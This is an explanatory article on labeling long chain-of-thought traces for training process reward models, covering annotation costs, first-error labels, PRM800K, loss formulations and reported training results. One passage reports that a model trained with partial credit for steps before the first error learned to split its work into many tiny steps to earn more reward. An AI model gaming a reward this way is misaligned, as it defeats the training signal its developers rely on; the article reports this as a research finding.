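# First-error and partial labeling of long chain-of-thought traces

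## What grading a long reasoning trace involves and what it costs

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a large language model writes before or with its answer. Grading a trace means reading that text and judging whether the reasoning holds, which is different from checking the final answer and takes much longer. An expert can spend an hour or two on a single trace. Researchers have therefore tried to reduce the work by having graders record only the first error, stop reading once they find it, check only selected parts of the text, or grade only some of the traces. All of these methods save labor and lose information, but how much they save relative to what they lose differs considerably.

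### Traces, steps and labels

A step is the smallest unit of a trace that an annotator judges, often a line or a paragraph. Researchers divide traces into steps in different ways. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, told the models to mark the steps as they wrote. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, split the finished text at blank lines to build DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 traces on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. This produces many small steps, some of which add almost nothing, so they had GPT-4 group consecutive steps into sections that each do one sub-task, and people labeled the sections. A prefix is the trace from its beginning up to a given step.

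The cheapest grade is an outcome label, a single label for the whole trace that says whether the final answer is correct. A program can assign it if there is an answer key, but without one, even this label is expensive. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, annotators replayed each run, judged it as a whole, and wrote down their reasons. The work took roughly 800 hours, with three annotators per run plus review.

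An outcome label also misses faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives 237 traces two labels each, one for the final answer and one for the first step with a genuine error. Of the 154 traces with a correct answer, 24 (about one in six) contained a reasoning error, though the rate will vary with the questions and the models. For the 83 traces with a wrong answer, the outcome label doesn't show where the reasoning first went wrong.

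### Why people still label steps

One reason to label steps is to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores the steps of new traces. Developers use the scores as rewards when they train other models, or to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Machines can also label steps, typically by testing whether a step can still lead to the right answer. But Pandit and colleagues point out that a PRM trained on these labels measures whether a step could lead to a correct answer, which an incorrect step can also do.

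Benchmarks need human labels as a reference for scoring graders. The PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, which asks a model to name the first wrong step of a mathematical solution or say there is none. It scored 37.3 on the same task with harder olympiad problems from Pandit and colleagues. Measuring that drop required new labels on hard problems. People also build such references for agents, systems that carry out a task over many actions such as web searches and program runs. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students searched agent histories for the step at the root of each failure, and the finished benchmark contains 1,140 failed runs.

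People also check labels made by machines. *ARBOR* (2026) presents an automatic method for finding failures in long traces. Four language-technology researchers read the flagged steps along with the steps around them, and confirmed 110 (62.5%) of the 176 flags on which they reached a decision.

### Full labeling of a 40-step trace

Full labeling means judging every step, and it is the baseline for designs that require less labeling. In an invented example, a model works through a counting problem in 40 steps. At step 12 it counts one group twice, and it builds on the inflated total through step 19. At step 20 it notices the double count and restores the right total. This is a self-correction, a later step that repairs or abandons an earlier error. At step 33 it makes a new multiplication error and carries the result to a wrong answer at step 40.

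| Steps | What happens | Full label | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | Sound work | Correct | 11 |
| 12–19 | First error, then work that builds on it | Incorrect | 8 |
| 20–32 | Self-correction, then sound work | Correct | 13 |
| 33–40 | Second error, carried to the answer | Incorrect | 8 |

Full labeling gives 24 correct and 16 incorrect steps. The outcome label is simply "wrong".

Those counts depend on how annotators treat steps that build on an earlier error. Pandit and colleagues told their annotators to mark such steps incorrect, even when the step's own arithmetic is right, and the table follows that rule. Many school examiners instead give credit for sound work on a wrong input ("error carried forward"). Under their rule, only steps 12 and 33 would be incorrect, leaving 38 correct. Error rates from two datasets are hard to compare without knowing which rule the annotators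 of each followed.

### Measured costs

The best-documented case of full labeling in mathematics is that of Pandit and colleagues, who collected 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Their 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, judged all 1,860 steps. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, and the longest took up to four hours. The averages imply a total of 510 hours, consistent with the paper's figure of "over 500". Solutions averaged about nine steps, so the first grading alone took nearly ten minutes per step. These were exam-style written proofs, which are much denser than the thinking a model does before it answers.

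Most other published timings come from agent logs. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) used 148 logs of agents that researched questions on the web or fixed software bugs. Annotators read each log's model calls and tool calls in order and recorded the category, evidence and impact of every error. This took 30 minutes for a web log and 40 for a software log. Four rounds of verification at 20 minutes each brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes, so checking the labels took at least twice as long as making them. In a sample of 63 logs, reviewers changed between 5 and 6 percent of the entries.

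Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* that three experts spent a total of 84.3 hours (30.9, 30.2 and 23.2) labeling the 184 failure logs in their Who&When dataset. The experts labeled only one step per log, the earliest whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and recorded the agent responsible and the reason.

| Source | Material | What people recorded | Human time per trace |
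|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | Written mathematical solutions | A verdict on every step | 153 minutes |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Agent logs | Every error, with category and evidence | 110–120 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agent logs | The earliest decisive error | 27.5 minutes |

Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBENCH*, convert the two agent figures into money at $20 an hour and get about $38 and $9.20 per log. (They describe the 27.5 minutes as time per annotator, but 84.3 hours over 184 logs works out to 27.5 minutes for all three combined.) Most of the difference comes from verification, not from the number of errors recorded. Before any verification, the logs with every error recorded took 30 to 40 minutes, not far above the 27.5 that Zhang and colleagues needed with discussion and cross-checking included. The two sets of logs differ, so this is weak evidence,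 but it suggests that recording fewer errors does not by itself save an annotator much reading.

### How long traces have become

He and colleagues collected traces from early reasoning models that averaged 4,418 tokens and 16 sections, and the longest had 13,246 tokens and 53 sections. A token is a word or part of a word, and a thousand tokens make roughly 750 English words. Later measurements on competition mathematics are well above that average. In *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-4B generated 17,790 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, an American high-school contest, from prompts of about 200 tokens.

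The range is wider still when counted in steps. *TRACES* (2026), a study of how to cut reasoning short, reports step counts for several open models. One averaged 40 steps on grade-school word problems, the same length as the invented trace above. Another, DS-14B, averaged 469 steps of about 28 tokens each on AIME problems, which makes the invented trace short by comparison.

Stronger models do not necessarily write more. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored level on the main index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, but GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000. The index mixes several kinds of task, including agent work, so these figures are only a rough guide to the length of pure reasoning.

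At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, 4,418 tokens take about 14 minutes to read, 17,790 take nearly an hour, and 78,000 take four hours. These times exclude judging the steps, and algebra takes longer to read than ordinary prose.

### Reading, judging and reconstructing context

Annotators spend the time in these figures on three kinds of work. One is reading, which takes longer as the text grows. *SearchAuditor* (2026), on agents that search the web, reports that the average failed run has 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens, and calls unguided end-to-end reading "prohibitively slow". A language model therefore first proposed regions where an error might lie, and annotators checked, moved or discarded them. This reduces reading, but annotators may miss errors outside the proposed regions. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a more cautious method, used on 1,794 runs of coding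 agents with more than 63,000 steps in total. A model drafted the annotations, but two people still reviewed each complete run and settled every label, so the draft saved them some writing and searching but no reading.

The time needed to judge a step depends on how hard the step is and how much the annotator must write. Pandit and colleagues' olympiad graders had to confirm that every assumption of a cited theorem held and that the solution stated its conclusion correctly. When a solution claimed that a second case followed "by a similar argument", they had to check that it did. For comparison, *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports times for ordinary preference judgments on chatbot conversations. Choosing a response took under a minute, and explaining the choice aloud took another four and a half to five minutes. If step labeling is similar, which it may not be, writing explanations can take longer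 than reaching the verdicts.

Third, an annotator has to know what earlier steps established before judging a step that relies on them. In the example, nobody can judge step 33 without knowing which total the model was using. The trace contains an inflated total from step 12 and the restored one from step 20, so someone who starts reading at step 33 has to go back and find out which one holds. In agent logs, the context may lie outside the text. When an agent failed to find a fact on a website, the experts working with Zhang and colleagues had to visit the site to learn whether the fact was there. Deshpande and colleagues left out such outside checks and note that including them would have added to their two hours.

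Their raw files averaged about 287,000 tokens for the web tasks and 617,000 for the software tasks, which is too much to read in 30 or 40 minutes. Much of this is presumably logging data that an annotator can safely skip. But "full" labeling here meant visiting every entry without reading every word, so a baseline of this kind may itself contain missed errors.

### The partial designs

First-error labeling records only the number of the earliest wrong step, or that the trace has none. In the example, the label is 12. Under the stop-at-first rule, the annotator stops at the first step they judge wrong. When checking at fixed intervals or by binary search, the annotator judges selected positions and uses the verdicts to narrow down the location of an error. A spot check covers a sampled part of the trace, such as steps 31 to 35. The last design applies to the collection of traces. People grade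 only some of them, and under active learning the current model helps determine which items they label next.

These designs reduce the three kinds of work unequally. Stopping at the first error, step 12 in the example, saves all the work on the remaining 28 steps, but this method saves nothing on a trace with no errors. Spot-checking steps 31 to 35 reduces the judgments from 40 to 5, but it reduces the reading by much less if the annotator has to go back to step 20 to find the total in use. Skipping a trace saves all the time it would have taken but doesn't reduce the work on each remaining trace.

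## Recording only the earliest error

A first-error label identifies the first wrong step and implies that no earlier step is wrong. It leaves the later steps unlabeled, and developers who train PRMs on such labels have handled those steps differently.

### The instruction to annotators

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, collected first-error labels on model-written solutions to grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a "major mistake", if there was one. A step qualifies if it states something incorrect, or if the correct solution can no longer be reached "without undoing that step". The second condition covers a step that is true but commits the solution to a dead end. In the 40-step example, the label stays at step 12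 even though the model repairs the error at step 20.

Annotators gave one position for each of 1,560 solutions. From these positions, the researchers derived a label for every step, giving 9,856 step labels in total, or a little over six per solution on average.

Uesato and colleagues at first also asked annotators to correct the mistaken step, but they gave this up. Some corrected steps put the result of a calculation before the calculation, which is hard for a model that writes from left to right. Others stayed too close to the reference solution when the model had been following a different but valid approach. The researchers also had no easy way to compute agreement between annotators on rewritten steps, as they could with step numbers.

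### Positive, negative and neutral steps in PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, the best-known human-labeled dataset of this kind. Its training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 GPT-4 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. Labelers rated the steps of each solution in order as positive, negative or neutral. In the phase that produced about 95% of the labels, they stopped at the first negative step. The position of that step is the first-error label, and the earlier ratings add only whether each preceding step was positive or neutral.

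The paper defines the three ratings twice, and the definitions don't quite match. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral is for ambiguous cases, such as a subtly misleading step or a technically valid but poor suggestion. In the appendix on labeling instructions, a neutral step must be appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step must also make progress toward the solution. All other steps are negative. A subtly misleading step is therefore neutral under the first definition and probably negative under the second.

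The appendix version also counts a correct step as negative, and ends the task there, if a labeler can't easily verify the step's calculation. Some first-error positions in PRM800K may therefore come before the first mathematical error, and anyone using them to study where models go wrong would need to allow for that.

Neutral ratings let the researchers put off deciding how to treat ambiguous steps. When Lightman and colleagues later used their PRM to pick the best of many solutions, counting neutral as positive or as negative changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. They gave labelers the correct final answer but, unlike Uesato, no reference solution, to avoid biasing them toward one path.

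One of the raw records OpenAI published shows how much a first-error label can leave out. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, and the model's solution has 16 steps. The labeler rated the first two steps neutral, since they only restate the task and propose a plan. Step 3 factors 200,000 as 2⁹·5⁴, which equals 320,000, and the labeler rated it negative. The labeler then rated four alternative versions of step 3 and stopped after 4 minutes and 38 seconds. The record therefore holds seven ratings, five of them for step 3 and none for the 13 steps after it.

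Steps 4 to 16 have no rating. Steps 4 to 13 correctly work out the prime factors of 20!, which has nothing to do with the mistake about 200,000. Step 14 states a valid rule for finding a common factor. Only steps 15 and 16 use the faulty factorization. So 11 of the 13 unrated steps are correct, even under the strict rule that counts any step built on an earlier error as wrong.

### Reasons for ignoring the later steps

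Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for supervising only up to the first incorrect step. The first is that it simplifies the comparison between PRMs and models trained on outcome labels. For a correct solution, both kinds of label indicate that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both indicate that a mistake exists, and the step labels add only its location. Labels on later steps would have increased the PRM's information advantage.

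This reason concerns the design of one experiment. It depends on later labels carrying information, so it doesn't support leaving them out when the aim is simply the best PRM. The equivalence for correct solutions also fails when the outcome label comes from checking the final answer, because a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that such solutions get the wrong grade.

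Their other reason is that the two kinds of label take similar work when a problem has no easily checked answer. They argue that deciding whether a solution is correct then amounts to finding its first mistake. This holds for a grader who reads from the beginning. But any mistake is enough to reject a solution, so a grader who happened to notice the multiplication error at step 33 could reject it without finding the one at step 12. For correct solutions, the work is the same, because a grader has to check every step before accepting one. The argument doesn't apply when there is an answer key, because the outcome label then takes almost no work.

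A third reason, now common in the literature, is that it is unclear what "correct" means for the steps after an error. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, call the correctness of later steps "genuinely difficult to define". Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, go further and call it "ill-defined", because later steps inherit the error. They credit this point to Lightman and colleagues, whose paper gives only the two reasons above.

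A step that does sound arithmetic on a wrong number is hard to label because the strict rule and "error carried forward" lead to opposite labels. A step that doesn't use the wrong number, like the factoring of 20!, is much easier. A step that repairs the error, a case that Jia and colleagues set aside in their main text, doesn't pose this difficulty in the same way. Annotators can label past the first error if they have rules for these cases, so the problem is better described as a missing convention.

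### Three training targets from one label

Suppose a trace has $T$ steps and the first wrong step is step $j$, with $j = T+1$ if no step is wrong. A PRM reads the problem and the steps so far and outputs a probability after each step. Developers can turn $j$ into a training target for those probabilities in three ways.

**Prefix labels.** Uesato and colleagues marked every step before $j$ correct and every step from $j$ onward incorrect. The label at step $t$ is then $y_t = 1$ if $t < j$ and $y_t = 0$ otherwise. It is a statement about the whole prefix: are all the steps so far correct? If $q_t$ is the model's probability that they are, the usual loss is the cross-entropy over all $T$ steps:

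$$L_{\text{prefix}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[y_t \log q_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-q_t)\right]$$

Jia and colleagues state formally that a prefix containing an error stays erroneous however it continues, so prefix labels can switch from correct to incorrect but never back.

The annotation tool Potato also makes this conversion. Its documentation page, *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, describes a default mode in which the annotator clicks the first incorrect step. The tool then marks all earlier steps correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. The page recommends this mode for people who want fast labels and assume that a solution can't recover from an error. It defines the value for "incorrect" as "the step hurt", so in the 40-step example the tool would record that step 20 hurt, even though it repairs the double count. Users can check the exported file to see which mode the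 annotator used.

**Masked labels.** The alternative is to leave the steps after $j$ out of the loss. Let $r_t$ be the model's probability that step $t$ is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. The sum now stops at the first error, or at the end of the trace if there is no error. With $m = \min(j, T)$,

$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left[y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\right]$$

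The labels for a trace are then all ones, or ones followed by a single zero. Duan and colleagues train this way, and Lightman and colleagues did essentially the same, except that their model predicted three ratings instead of two.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the paper that introduced Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also removed every step after one labeled incorrect. They argued that the validity of these later steps "becomes irrelevant" and that keeping them might confuse the model.

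However, their labels were machine-generated and had a different meaning. A model wrote eight continuations from each step, and the step counted as incorrect if none of them reached the right answer. For the final PRMs, they kept only the solutions where a second model, which judged the steps directly, agreed about where the error was. In the 40-step example, some of the eight continuations from step 12 might well fix the double count, as the trace itself does. Step 12 would then count as correct based on the continuations alone, and the cut would come later.

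**A position.** The third option is to have the model predict $j$ itself, a choice among $T+1$ possibilities. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, build this prediction from the same step probabilities $r_t$. For the first error to be at step $j$, all the steps before it must be right and step $j$ must be wrong:

$$p(j) = (1-r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t \quad (j \le T), \qquad p(T+1) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

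These $T+1$ probabilities add up to 1, and training maximizes the logarithm of the one for the labeled position:

$$\log p(j) = \log(1-r_j) + \sum_{t<j}\log r_t \quad (j \le T)$$

If the trace has no error, the first term drops out and the sum runs over all $T$ steps. The negative of this expression is the masked loss before dividing by $m$. Suppose a PRM gives 0.95 to each of the first 11 steps of the example and 0.30 to step 12. It then assigns position 12 a probability of 0.95¹¹ × 0.70, or about 0.40. Using natural logarithms, the position loss is 0.92, and the masked loss is 0.92 divided by 12, or 0.077.

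Predicting the position of the first error is nearly the same method as masking the steps after it, but the weighting differs. If each trace's loss is divided by its number of labeled steps, every trace counts equally, and an error at step 3 gets a third of its trace's weight while an error at step 12 gets a twelfth. Without that division, every labeled step counts equally, so traces with long correct prefixes have the most influence. Implementations can average in other ways, so the name of a loss isn't enough to tell which weighting it uses.

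Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, derive the same product by modeling the chance $h_t = 1 - r_t$ that step $t$ is the first to go wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. They also add a term that ties the step scores to whether the final answer is correct. They define going wrong as entering a state from which the trace can no longer yield the correct answer. By that definition, the 40-step trace doesn't go wrong at step 12, since it recovers, and step 33 is the better candidate. A trace that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning never goes wrong. A PRM trained this way therefore learns something different from one trained on human first-error labels, even though the formula is the same.

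### The 40-step trace under each target

With the label 12, the targets for the example look like this beside the full labels:

| Steps | Number of steps | Full label | Prefix label | Masked label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | 11 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 12 | 1 | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 13–19 | 7 | Incorrect | Incorrect | None |
| 20–32 | 13 | Correct | Incorrect | None |
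| 33–40 | 8 | Incorrect | Incorrect | None |

Masking leaves 28 steps unlabeled, 70% of the trace. A PRM trained this way will still score step 25 of a new trace, but if that step follows an error, the score is an extrapolation, because the training data had no labels for steps after an error.

Prefix labels cover all 40 steps and mark those same 28 incorrect. Judged individually, 13 of the 28 are correct: the self-correction at step 20 and the sound work that follows it through step 32. Under the "error carried forward" rule, 27 of the 28 would be correct and only step 33 would be incorrect.

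The 13 prefix labels that differ from the full labels are still correct, because a prefix label records whether all the steps so far are correct, while a full label records whether that step is correct. Step 25 is correct, but its prefix label is negative because step 12 was wrong. Computing a step error rate from the prefix labels would therefore give 29 out of 40, or 72.5%, where the full labels give 40%.

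The same confusion can affect training. Suppose a PRM gives step 25 a score of 0.9 because the step is sound. Under prefix labels, this adds 2.3 to the total loss, more than the 0.92 from the first 12 steps combined in the calculation above. To avoid the penalty, the PRM has to keep giving low scores because of the error at step 12, even after the model has fixed it. That is reasonable for a PRM meant to certify that a whole written proof is free of errors, but if the PRM is meant to guide a model that is still reasoning, fixing a mistake never improves the score.

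The two kinds of score also combine differently. Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying its step scores. Each score concerns one step, so the product is the probability that every step is correct. A prefix score at the last step is already that probability. Multiplying all the prefix scores would penalize the trace for step 12 at that step and again at each of the 28 steps after it.

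### Upper limits on information

Information theory offers a rough way to compare the labels. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A label with $n$ possible values can carry at most $\log_2 n$ bits. For a 40-step trace the limits are:

| Label | Possible values | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | 2 | 1 bit |
| First-error label | 41 | log₂ 41, about 5.4 bits |
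| Full labels, correct or incorrect | 2⁴⁰ | 40 bits |

Converting a first-error label into prefix labels doesn't increase the information it can carry. The conversion produces 40 labels, but the position of the first error determines all of them, so together they carry at most 5.4 bits. By the same reasoning, the 9,856 step labels of Uesato and colleagues carry at most about 4,500 bits. PRM800K's neutral ratings add information, though about progress rather than correctness. If the first negative is at step 12, the choice between positive and neutral on the 11 earlier steps could add up to 11 bits.

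A label carries the most information it can only if all its values are equally likely, and in practice they aren't. Only 14.2% of the traces in PRM800K end in a correct solution, largely because Lightman and colleagues chose convincing wrong ones for labeling. At that rate, an outcome label carries about 0.6 bits. If 60% of 40-step traces contain no error and the first errors in the rest are spread evenly over the steps, a first-error label carries about 3.1 bits. Part of this information is already known if an answer key has shown that the answer is wrong, because the label can then hardly be "no error".

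Full labels fall furthest below their limit in bits because neighboring steps tend to share a verdict. The example's 40 labels switch only three times, at steps 12, 20 and 33. There are 9,139 ways to place three switches in a 40-step trace, so once the number of switches and the first verdict are known, about 13 bits specify the rest. Annotators' mistakes further reduce the information in every kind of label. Bits measure only how many possibilities a label rules out, not how much a PRM improves by training on it.

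## What first-error labels have been worth in training

To measure the value of first-error labels, researchers train one model on outcome labels and another on error positions, then compare how well each picks out good solutions. The error positions made almost no difference to final answers in 2022, but they made a large difference in 2023, with nearly 50 times as many labeled solutions. Several methods from 2026 match process reward models (PRMs) trained on human-labeled positions while using few or no such labels, although some of those comparisons were unlikely to detect a difference.

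### Little difference on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learned from whether the final answer was right, and a PRM learned from first-error labels. For each test problem, the language model wrote 96 solutions and a reward model chose one.

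The paper reports two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems where the chosen solution still contains a wrong step. People judged the steps on 200 problems per model. Some of the models were also trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward.

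| Training of the language model | Method of choosing a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
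| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Without reinforcement learning, replacing the ORM with the PRM lowered final-answer error by 0.7 points and trace error by 0.9. On 200 problems, 0.9 points is about two solutions, much less than the disagreement between raters. The ORM's trace error was 0.6% if both raters had to find an error and 8.3% if one was enough. After reinforcement learning, the ORM did slightly better. So the experiment doesn't show whether first-error labels helped.

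The table shows one big difference in trace error, 19.8% against 11.4%. The paper counts this as a benefit of process supervision, but it comes from imitating complete human-written solutions, not from first-error labels.

Two details make this small effect less surprising. The PRM started from the ORM's parameters, so the comparison measures what 1,560 labeled solutions add to a model already trained on about 680,000 outcome labels (96 solutions for each of 7,118 training problems). The ORM had also already learned much of what the step labels could add, since its step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be particular to mathematics, where wrong steps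 rarely lead to right answers.

### A large difference on competition problems

Lightman and colleagues ran a similar comparison with models built on GPT-4 and the harder MATH dataset of competition problems. In their best-of-N test, a model writes N solutions to each problem and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The PRM trained on PRM800K picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat the ORM at every N, and its lead grew with N.

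The PRM also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the base model couldn't have seen in training. It got 72.9% right, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. Its lead over the ORM was largest on AP Calculus (86.7% against 68.9%, or eight questions out of 45) and smallest on the AMC contests (53.2% against 49.1%).

However, these two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and sampled at random, while the PRM's consisted mostly of convincing wrong solutions. Some of the ORM's labels were also wrong, because they came from an answer key. Any of these differences could have affected the result.

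A second experiment removed them. Lightman and colleagues took smaller models, with about 200 times less pretraining compute, and sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. They then labeled the same solutions in three ways, with the large PRM standing in for human labelers:

- step labels from the large PRM
- a single verdict on the whole solution, also from the large PRM
- a check of the final answer.

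Step labels produced the best reward model at every dataset size, measured by best-of-500. Whole-solution verdicts came second and answer checking last. The gap between step labels and whole-solution verdicts is the best evidence in either study that locating the error helps, because both used the same solutions and grader, and step labels added only the error's position. The gap between whole-solution verdicts and answer checking shows the harm of rewarding right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

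The grader in this experiment is a model, though, and it labels steps more consistently than a group of people would. The benefit might be larger or smaller with human labels.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the benefit to easier credit assignment, which means working out which step caused a failure. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so labeling a solution "wrong" adds little information unless the label also gives the error's position.

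### Reconciling the two studies

Lightman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Uesato and colleagues to the amount of data. In Lightman's small-scale experiment, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, but process supervision performed better when both were plentiful. Uesato and colleagues had a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision.

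This is plausible, but the two studies also differ in the strength of the base model and the difficulty of the problems. The base model's strength is less likely to matter, since labeling the error's location also helped weaker models in the small-scale experiment. Difficulty is harder to rule out. Uesato's solutions averaged about six steps, so an outcome label left far fewer places where the error could be. The direct test would be to collect many more first-error labels on grade-school problems, which neither study did.

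The studies also don't conflict on trace error, because Lightman and colleagues scored only final answers. They showed that error positions help a reward model find right answers, but they didn't measure how often those answers rest on sound reasoning.

### Rewarding the steps before the first error

Both studies used first-error labels to train a reward model. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the position of the first error directly as part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

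The starting point is GRPO, the standard method, in which the model writes a group of solutions to a problem. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. Training then makes the above-average solutions more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Every token in a wrong solution gets the same penalty, including those in correct steps. If all the solutions in a group are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

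In a sample of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. Liu and colleagues also tried restarting from these openings on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. On 8 problems where 32 attempts had all failed, at least one restart succeeded. But they made 32 attempts from each opening, and so many more in total, so some of those successes may be due to the extra attempts.

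Their rule gives partial credit to the opening. For token $t$ of a solution, the credit is

$$A_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer is right}\\ \alpha & \text{if it is wrong and } t \text{ lies before the first error}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the experiments. The method averages the credit over the tokens of each solution, averages those results over the group, and subtracts the group average from every $A_t$. A positive result makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

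Suppose the model writes eight solutions to the counting problem, one right and seven like the 40-step trace, with steps of equal length. The group average is (1 + 7 × 0.5 × 11/40) / 8, or 0.245. After subtracting this average, steps 1 to 11 of the wrong traces get +0.255 and steps 12 to 40 get −0.245. With outcome rewards alone, all 40 steps would get −0.125 before GRPO's usual rescaling. If all eight solutions were wrong, outcome rewards would give every step zero, while this rule would give the first 11 steps +0.36 and the rest −0.14.

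The example also shows two weaknesses. First, the penalty covers step 20, where the model repairs its own mistake, and the sound work after it. Second, if four of the eight solutions were right, the group average would rise to 0.57, so even the correct opening would get a slight penalty. Liu and colleagues prevent the second problem for the strongest of their three models by raising any negative value in the opening to zero.

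A third problem was that the model learned during training to split its work into many tiny steps, which moved more text ahead of the first error and so earned more credit. Liu and colleagues responded by withholding credit from the end of the text before the first error, for as many tokens as the prompt contains. This greatly reduced the number of steps.

The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. The two middle columns show earlier methods that also use step-level information but turn it into one reward for the whole solution.

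| Model | Outcome rewards (GRPO) | Share of steps before the first error | Average PRM score plus outcome | Credit for the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 32.4 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 43.1 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

The gains over GRPO are 1.4 to 1.9 points. For the 8B model, about two-thirds of the gain comes from one contest, HMMT February 2025, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. The method in the second column also depends on where the first error is, yet it did worse than plain GRPO on two of the three models. Knowing the position seems to help only when the reward differs between the steps before and after it.

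Liu and colleagues located these errors with a model, the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, rather than with human annotators. They took the first step that scored below 0.8 as the first error, a threshold they chose using ProcessBench.

### PRMs trained with few or no human step labels

If models can locate first errors well enough for reinforcement learning, it is reasonable to ask what human positions still add. Four approaches from 2026 bear on this. Most of them report ProcessBench scores, which combine two accuracies: $a_e$, the share of flawed solutions where the PRM names exactly the right step, and $a_c$, the share of sound solutions that it passes as sound. The score is their harmonic mean,

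$$F_1=\frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e+a_c}$$

which stays low if either accuracy is low. The base models and training traces differ from paper to paper, so only comparisons within a paper are reliable.

**Learning positions from whole-trace labels.** Jia and colleagues train a PRM that gives each prefix a probability $p_t$ of containing an error, but they supervise it only with a label for the whole trace. The method combines the probabilities into one prediction:

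$$\hat p=\sum_{t} w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{p_k/\tau}}$$

Prefixes that look wrong get more weight, especially when $\tau$ is small. Suppose the PRM gives 0.1 to the first 11 prefixes of the 40-step trace and 0.9 to the other 29. A plain average would be 0.68, and training would push up the 11 low values to bring the average closer to 1. With $\tau = 0.2$, the combined prediction is already 0.89, so training pushes the correct prefixes up much less. Similar prefixes also occur in error-free traces, where training pushes their values down. When Jia and colleagues used only the largest $p_t$, the PRM ignored every prefix except the last.

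A 7B model trained with only final-answer labels scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, and a 3B model scored 37.6. The best competing methods that also relied on answers scored 38.1 and 30.9. The 7B model was still poor at finding errors in solutions to hard problems. On the Omni-MATH portion, it accepted 84.6% of error-free solutions but located the error in only 11.3% of flawed ones.

In their most useful experiment for this question, Jia and colleagues trained two PRMs on the same 30,000 traces from PRM800K, half of which contained errors. One was trained on the human first-error positions and the other only on whether each trace contained an error. The second scored 64.3, which they describe as "closely matching" the first. This may not contradict the small-scale result of Lightman and colleagues, where location clearly helped, because the base model is much newer, the test is different, and Jia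 and colleagues report the best of several values of $\tau$ on the benchmark itself. On a set of questions from 14 subjects, where they chose $\tau$ on separate data, step labels scored higher, at 49.5 against 46.0.

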